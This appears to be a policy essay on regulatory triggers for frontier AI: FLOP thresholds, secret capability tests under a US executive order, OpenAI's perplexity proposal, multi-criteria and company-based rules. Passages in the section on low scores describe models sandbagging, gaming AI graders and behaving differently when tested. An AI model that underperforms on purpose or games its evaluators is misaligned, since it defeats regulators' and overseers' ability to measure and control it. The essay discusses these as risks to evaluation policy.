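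In June 2026, Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI that summer, argued for capability-based triggers. Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher, replied that a FLOP limit protects smaller models. It protects them because a developer far below the limit knows from its computing bill that it is exempt, whereas a capability-based trigger exempts a model only after somebody has tested it.

Transformer argued in 2024 that tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. Requiring them for every new model would ruin many start-ups and lead to thousands of tests of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. A regulator could reduce the cost by starting with a cheap general test and requiring the expensive one only for models that did well. Every developer would still have to run the general test and keep the result.

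Shavit makes a strong argument about the cost of testing, but it doesn't show that a small model with a dangerous ability should be exempt from the duty. If a future model trained with 10^24 FLOP could help somebody make a biological weapon, its small size would be a poor reason to exempt it.

The protection also depends on where the limit is set. In late November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller firms, which are less able to absorb the cost. The two-tier rule also has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but at that level the compute provider writes a short report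 and the developer doesn't have to test anything. Sacks's objection therefore applies much more to a law that required safety tests from 10^25 FLOP.

### The American order with a secret test

The United States has had a capability-based trigger since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

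The request applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities reach a threshold in a classified test. Several agencies are responsible for building the test, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences or approvals.

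Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public test would show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models to do badly on it. But if the test is secret, companies that take part will presumably learn their own scores, while the public, smaller companies and academic researchers will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok adds that without security clearance, even a model's developers may not know.

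This is a serious defect, because a company can't plan for a duty it can't foresee. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. Export controls show how this could work. For decades they have included public limits, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the standard of evidence, but keep the test tasks classified.

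Vague rules also leave room for favouritism. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared the government could use its say over early access against companies it was in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

The framework was due in early August. De Mooy reports that by 5 August the White House had said it would keep the whole framework secret, not only the test. Reviews had by then gone ahead without published criteria or deadlines. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and about 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished selection rules. An export control order had also shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards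 and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October paper from the Federation of American Scientists on strengthening the order, argues that the country needs verifiable evidence about AI rather than faith in institutions.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how many models have met the threshold or judge whether the test measures cyber ability well, so the order is weak evidence for or against capability-based triggers in general. The order's 30-day period comes just before release, when the developer has finished most or all of the training. A company that kept a model for its own staff would have no release date to count back from.

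### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurement that developers can make much earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing companies' base models (models after pre-training and before most post-training) by how well they predict unseen text.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithms and averages them:

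log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms add up to −2.30, and dividing by −3 gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

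The table shows the figures Pachocki published for OpenAI and one from Microsoft. The third column converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
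| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | – |
| Recent OpenAI models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no number or date for the first limit. A reporting rule could use the same measure to trigger full disclosure rather than a pause, for example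 when a base model's score falls below, say, 0.70.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it can fall when a developer finds a more efficient method of pre-training, even if the FLOP total stays the same. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, in a comment that thezvi quotes. Developers can also measure perplexity on any copy of the model saved during pre-training, and they already do so.

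Its largest weakness is that it misses gains from post-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In the losses that Kaplan compared with capability scores, GPT-4.5 was at 0.876 and the more capable o3 was at 0.902, so a trigger at 0.90 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3. The gap between loss and capability could widen, because Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

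Scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One company's tokeniser, the program that divides the text, makes 250 tokens and the other's makes 200, so the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, which is 0.29 when converted to the usual unit, bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, says companies might need to report this unit instead of perplexity. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because the models share a tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data.

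The test data matter just as much. OpenAI's main test set is a snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Likewise, a model trained mostly on medical papers could be excellent but get a mediocre score on code. *Paloma* (Magnusson et al., 2023) presents a benchmark that measures fit to 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model's result on one kind may not carry over to the others. A regulator could keep a similarly broad, secret collection and renew it regularly.

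Reactions to the proposal were mixed. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might result from how the company measured it, though thezvi doubted this. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but thezvi complained in November that the company had not named a concrete measure to use instead.

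Even if scores could be compared perfectly, the regulator would have to guess how capable a model with a given score is. Nobody knows how predictable the test text is, so nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability. A model at a limit of 0.70 could therefore be slightly more capable than one at 0.76, or much more capable.

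### When a low score proves little

Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid this guesswork, but they depend on assumptions that may be wrong. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), such tests assume that the testers have thought of all the serious threats, that the test tasks are valid substitutes for real attacks, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The paper proposes requiring developers to state and justify these assumptions.

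A high score is fairly good evidence of ability even when the testers were careless, because a model can't break into 65 programs without being capable of it, but a low score is evidence of safety only if all of the assumptions hold. Errors in a capability-based trigger will therefore mostly let dangerous models through. A developer that runs the test itself has little reason to prevent this, since trying harder to draw out the ability could bring a duty it would rather avoid. If users later find a way to get more from the model, it may also reach the legal threshold months after scoring below it in the official test.

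Outside testers would have better incentives but less access. The law scholar Kevin Frazier warned at a panel that only people with enough computing power could do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026).

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Kaplan has noted that newer models are more aware of being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls towards 0.70. thezvi's review of OpenAI's November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns of sandbagging, which is doing worse than one can, and describes Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look safe, while pleasing the grader could inflate a weak model's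 score. These are one reviewer's judgements, and a regulator can't correct scores for either problem without reliable data on how often each occurs.

A test also stops showing how capable models are once they solve nearly every task in it. METR estimates the longest programming tasks a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, METR's figures could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

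The next step up, Claude Mythos Preview, was harder still to measure when METR tested it later that spring. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that a test requiring 80% or 95% would still have plenty of room to measure improvement.

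Marcus is right about the arithmetic, and the higher rate is the relevant one for a company that wants dependable software. It is less helpful for misuse, because an attacker who succeeds half the time and can try again without getting caught will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. A trigger set at 95% reliability would therefore come too late. The other remedy is to keep writing harder tasks, but the regulator would have to show that a score on the new test means the same as the legal score on the old one.

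### Testing during a training run

The 120-day run described earlier shows how much warning each measure could give. Suppose the developer spends the first 90 days on pre-training and the last 30 on post-training.

| Time | Training compute | Perplexity of the base model | Test of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Developer plans the total | Developer forecasts it from smaller runs | Developer can only guess from earlier models |
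| Days 1 to 90 | Provider keeps a running count | Developer measures it on saved copies | Possible, but scores may be far too low |
| Days 91 to 120 | Provider continues the count | Misses the new gains | Scores may rise quickly |
| After day 120 | Both know the total | Developer reports the final figure | Full testing is possible |

Compute is the only one of the three that a compute provider can measure, because the provider sees the chips but not the model. A capability-based trigger therefore can't replace the lower tier. Applying one would require examining the model, which only the developer and anyone it gives access to can do.

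A capability trigger could replace part of the upper tier. Duties that concern a finished model, such as reporting test results and describing safeguards, could depend on what the model can do. They would then apply to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. These duties should start when staff first use the model, not when it is released.

A capability trigger could give warning during training only if the developer tested unfinished copies of the model on a fixed schedule. Each copy would need brief post-training before the test, because a base model often can't follow instructions well enough to show what it could do. Even then, the warning could arrive after training had ended. If the developer tested every 30 days and each test took two weeks, a model that gained a dangerous ability on day 91 of a 120-day run would not enter its next test until day 120, and the result would arrive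 two weeks after the run ended.

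## How would a trigger with several criteria work?

A law can combine compute, which a developer knows early, with test results, which better indicate danger. It can also use other criteria, such as a company's spending or a model's number of users. How the law joins these criteria matters as much as which ones it includes.

### Three ways to join criteria

An "all" rule imposes a duty only on a model or company that meets every criterion. California's SB 53 uses one for its heavier duties, which apply only to companies with both a model above 10^26 FLOP and high revenue.

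Under an "any" rule, meeting one criterion is enough. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies prohibits certain deals involving a system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the data were mainly biological. According to Transformer, some versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that passed a compute threshold, cost a certain amount or had capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold.

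A "filter" rule uses a cheap criterion to select models for an expensive test, and the test result then decides the duty.

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical models to show which would require full disclosure. "Dangerous" means that the model reaches the score set by law on a test of a dangerous ability. We assume that the test is always right.

| Rule | A: 2 × 10^26, weak | B: 6 × 10^25, dangerous | C: 3 × 10^26, dangerous | D: 10^24, weak | Dangerous models missed | Needless disclosures | Models to test |
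|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, from 10^26 | Discloses | – | Discloses | – | 1 (B) | 1 (A) | 0 |
| All: 10^26 and dangerous | – | – | Discloses | – | 1 (B) | 0 | 2 (A, C) |
| Any: 10^26 or dangerous | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses | – | 0 | 1 (A) | 2 (B, D) |
| Filter: from 10^25, then a test | – | Discloses | Discloses | – | 0 | 0 | 3 (A, B, C) |

The filter rule makes no mistakes here, but it is an "all" rule with a lower compute threshold, since a model has to exceed 10^25 FLOP and fail the safety test. It does better than the "all" rule in the table only because B's compute lies between the two thresholds.

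The "any" rule also identifies B, but it requires testing small models. Large models don't need testing because they must disclose anyway. The table has only one model like D, but developers release thousands, so in practice there would be far more models to test.

Two assumptions make the filter rule look better. The first is that no dangerous model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If a fifth model, E, were dangerous at 5 × 10^24, only the "any" rule would catch it. The second is that the test never overlooks a dangerous model. If it overlooked one in five, the filter rule would miss an average of 0.4 of the two dangerous models in the table. On average, the "any" rule would miss 0.2, because C would have to be disclosed whatever its score, and the "all" rule would miss 1.2.

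This pattern is general. Suppose two independent criteria each identify 90% of dangerous models and wrongly select 10% of harmless ones. Requiring both would identify 81% of the dangerous models and wrongly select 1% of the harmless ones. Requiring at least one would identify 99% and wrongly select 19%. Compute and capability are related, so the real differences would be smaller, but each criterion added to a rule that requires all of them still creates another way to miss a dangerous model.

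### The case for filtering by compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a filter by pointing to a trade-off between how easy a metric is to measure and how closely it tracks risk. Compute is easy to measure early, so officials can use it to select models, then decide what happens next using slower measures that track risk more closely.

Until the tests were done, a developer above the threshold would take a few precautions, such as stronger security, and could later drop any that proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler give precedents from other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and fully assesses the ecological risk only if it is. The EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there.

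Transformer defends the same filter because it spares small developers the cost of tests. The article considers other filters, including money spent, number of users and "demonstrated impact", but finds them even less closely related to a model's performance than compute.

Both arguments date from 2024 and are based on the expectation that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute scaling. Since then, Anthropic has apparently trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a filter at that level would already exclude some of the models that most need testing.

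A filter at 10^25 is easier to defend. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than selecting a harmless one, because a later test can clear the harmless model but no later step catches a model the filter missed. The threshold should therefore be low and the duty it triggers light. Transformer suggests raising the threshold slowly, which would spare start-ups but miss more dangerous models.

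A lower threshold means more tests. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Testing that many would be a large job for a regulator, though far smaller than testing thousands.

### The EU's list of other criteria

The EU AI Act joins its criteria with an "any" rule, since a model can come under the systemic-risk duties by passing 10^25 FLOP or by the Commission's decision. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which Heim and Koessler list:

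- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's capabilities
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 business users in the Union have registered
- the number of registered end users

The annex gives the Commission a way to deal with model E, which is dangerous but below the compute threshold. It also lets the Commission look more closely at model D if thousands of businesses rely on it, because a fault could then do widespread damage even though the model is weak.

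The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII, so a model need not meet any fixed number of them. This lets officials respond to a model that nobody foresaw, but a developer whose training run is below 10^25 FLOP can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model.

### Covering companies instead of models

A trigger can also depend on who trains a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative, and that a law could instead count spending on computing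 alone, or combine either measure with a compute threshold.

They argue against thresholds for models by pointing to what happened after the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, when many people had expected its next frontier model to be much larger. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods, so a spending threshold should need fewer revisions.

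A company-wide rule also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might run hundreds of small models together as one system, or fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign rival build powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that has a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Together, the two could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

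Covering a company because of its budget also improves its incentives. If a duty depends on finding a dangerous ability, a developer has a reason not to look for one, whereas a company that is already covered gains nothing by not looking. It also wouldn't need to argue about whether an updated model is a new one, because it could report on all its models at regular intervals, and again before any major decision.

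This approach would close the gap that Anthropic's models revealed. A threshold of $1 billion in computing spending per half-year would almost certainly cover the company, which spends several times that much, however little compute its next model used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about evasion. A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

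They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well below the spending threshold. They admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the largest developers would need special rules even then. The rule could miss large training runs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Staff and experiments take up much of a research budget, but a company that spent $900 million a year could still train a model like C without being covered.

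*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses an "all" rule instead. Federal duties would apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI wants the rules to apply to only a handful of wealthy companies and to cover what those companies do with models they use only internally.

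ARI's spending test excludes few companies today. Heim and Koessler estimate that a single run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, and a developer able to pay for one probably trains other models too. But the price of computing halves about every 2.1 years, so in a little over four years the same run would cost less than $18 million. The spending test would then exempt many smaller companies that had passed the compute threshold. It can't bring in companies below the compute threshold, so the developer of B would be exempt however much it spent, unless it had also trained a larger model.

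### The price of more criteria

Some critics of compute thresholds are also wary of more complicated rules. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, share the usual objections to FLOP thresholds and also fear that developers will stop training just below one, leaving a model with errors that further training could have corrected. Yet they warn that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

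The number of criteria matters less than whether a company can work out for itself if the trigger applies. ARI's rule has two criteria, both of which a finance department can check. Under Annex XIII, which has seven, even a developer that knows all the facts can't be sure of the result.

Discretion also makes favouritism possible, as critics of the American order's secret test have warned. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, since later developers could compare their models with earlier cases.

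Some criteria also cause delay. A regulator that considers the number of users has to wait until people are using the model, and then needs time to collect figures and hear the developer's objections.

Finally, each criterion gives the parties something else to dispute. Under an "all" rule, a developer can avoid full disclosure by winning on any one criterion, while under an "any" rule the regulator needs to win on only one. Spending, for example, is no easier to define than compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts research aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, and a company could argue that much of its work was aimed at lesser abilities.

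Links between models are even harder to handle. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more difficult case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer's duties for the old model also apply to the new one, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. States might decide differently, so a developer could have duties for the same model in California but not in New York.

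The EU has a sensible way to discourage long disputes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a developer must prove its model is an exception to the 10^25 presumption. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. If it rejects the developer's arguments, the model counts as carrying systemic risk from the moment it met the legal condition, so the developer is not exempt for the months it spent arguing. Under a two-tier rule, regulators could likewise require disclosure first and consider objections afterwards.

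### Which criteria suit which tier

The lower tier needs criteria whose values somebody knows before or during the run. Several qualify, but the compute provider, which writes the anonymised report, can't see most of them.

| Criterion | When it becomes known | Who knows it | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned before the run, counted during it | Developer and provider | Yes | Yes |
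| Spending on rented chips | At booking | Developer and provider | Possible, but adds little to compute | Yes |
| Parameters, data, types of input and output | Before the run | Developer | No | Yes |
| Company's revenue and research budget | Each financial year | Developer | No | Yes |
| Results of capability tests | Roughly during training, reliably after it | Developer and testers | No | Yes, for duties on a finished model |
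| Number of users | After release | Developer or distributor | No | Only as a late addition |

Compute should therefore remain the lower tier's only criterion. The developer could send the model's parameter count and data size through the provider, but these figures would make the developer easier to identify and would add little information. Heim and Koessler point out that compute already reflects both, and that a developer can change the number of parameters without changing what the model can do.

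The upper tier can use more criteria, and it works best if meeting any one of them triggers full disclosure. Full disclosure could apply to every run above 10^26 FLOP, to every run above 10^25 FLOP by a company with a very large research budget, and to any model from a run above 10^25 FLOP that reaches a set score on a test of a dangerous ability.

Under this rule, the developers of A and C would disclose before training. B's developer would disclose after B's test, or before training if it were a large company. D's developer would have no duties. Nobody knows before the run that A will be weak, so its disclosure looks needless only in hindsight. A rule that waited for test results would also give no advance notice of C. Once tests had shown that A was harmless, the regulator could release its developer from any further duties.

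Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Officials could identify these firms most easily from a coded report, so the firms would lose little secrecy if the budget criterion required their names from 10^25 FLOP. But the remaining companies would become easier to identify. An anonymous report of a 9 × 10^25 FLOP run could have come only from a company with a modest research budget that had spent about $63 million on a single run, and there may be very few of those.

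The test criterion would demand more of developers. If every model from a lower-tier run needed a test, smaller firms would face the kind of burden that David Sacks objected to, even if most models needed only a cheap general test. The compute provider could tell the developer that its run had passed 10^25, and an approved tester could confirm to the regulator that the test had taken place, identifying the developer only by its code. The developer would have to give its name only if the model reached the set score.

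The trigger would still miss models like E unless the regulator also had a power like the one in Annex XIII. It would be wise to keep this power for exceptional cases, require the regulator to publish its reasons and let developers appeal.

### How to revise the thresholds

It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower an outdated threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless could also justify raising it, as could better defences against misuse.

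A law can either set a number and tell a regulator to update it, or set a formula that moves the threshold, for example to one tenth of the largest run so far. A formula avoids delay, but this one can only raise the threshold. If the largest run were 10^27 FLOP and grew fourfold a year, the upper threshold would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 in one year. A new model the size of C would then need only an anonymised report. If the lower threshold rose at the same rate, it would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, and a run the size of B would need no report at all. One company's giant run would also raise the thresholds for its competitors and so release them from their duties.

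The EU's experience shows that a regulator can be slow to change a threshold even when it doesn't need a new law to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but that work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

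A duty to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule would make such delays harder. ARI would require the regulator to reconsider the threshold at regular intervals and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capability. Heim and Koessler suggest a check at least every couple of months, but a developer planning a long run needs more stability. The regulator could check the evidence often but change the threshold at most once a year, with notice, and keep applying the old threshold to runs already under way. It could also be required to publish its reasons if it decided to change nothing.

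The two thresholds can be changed independently. The lower one can stay low while reports remain easy to prepare and few enough to read. The upper one should fall if tests keep finding dangerous abilities below it, and rise if most disclosures concern harmless models. The anonymised reports would help the regulator set the upper threshold, because they show how many runs lie between the two. If it considered lowering the upper threshold to 5 × 10^25, it could count last year's anonymised runs above that size to estimate how many more disclosures to expect.
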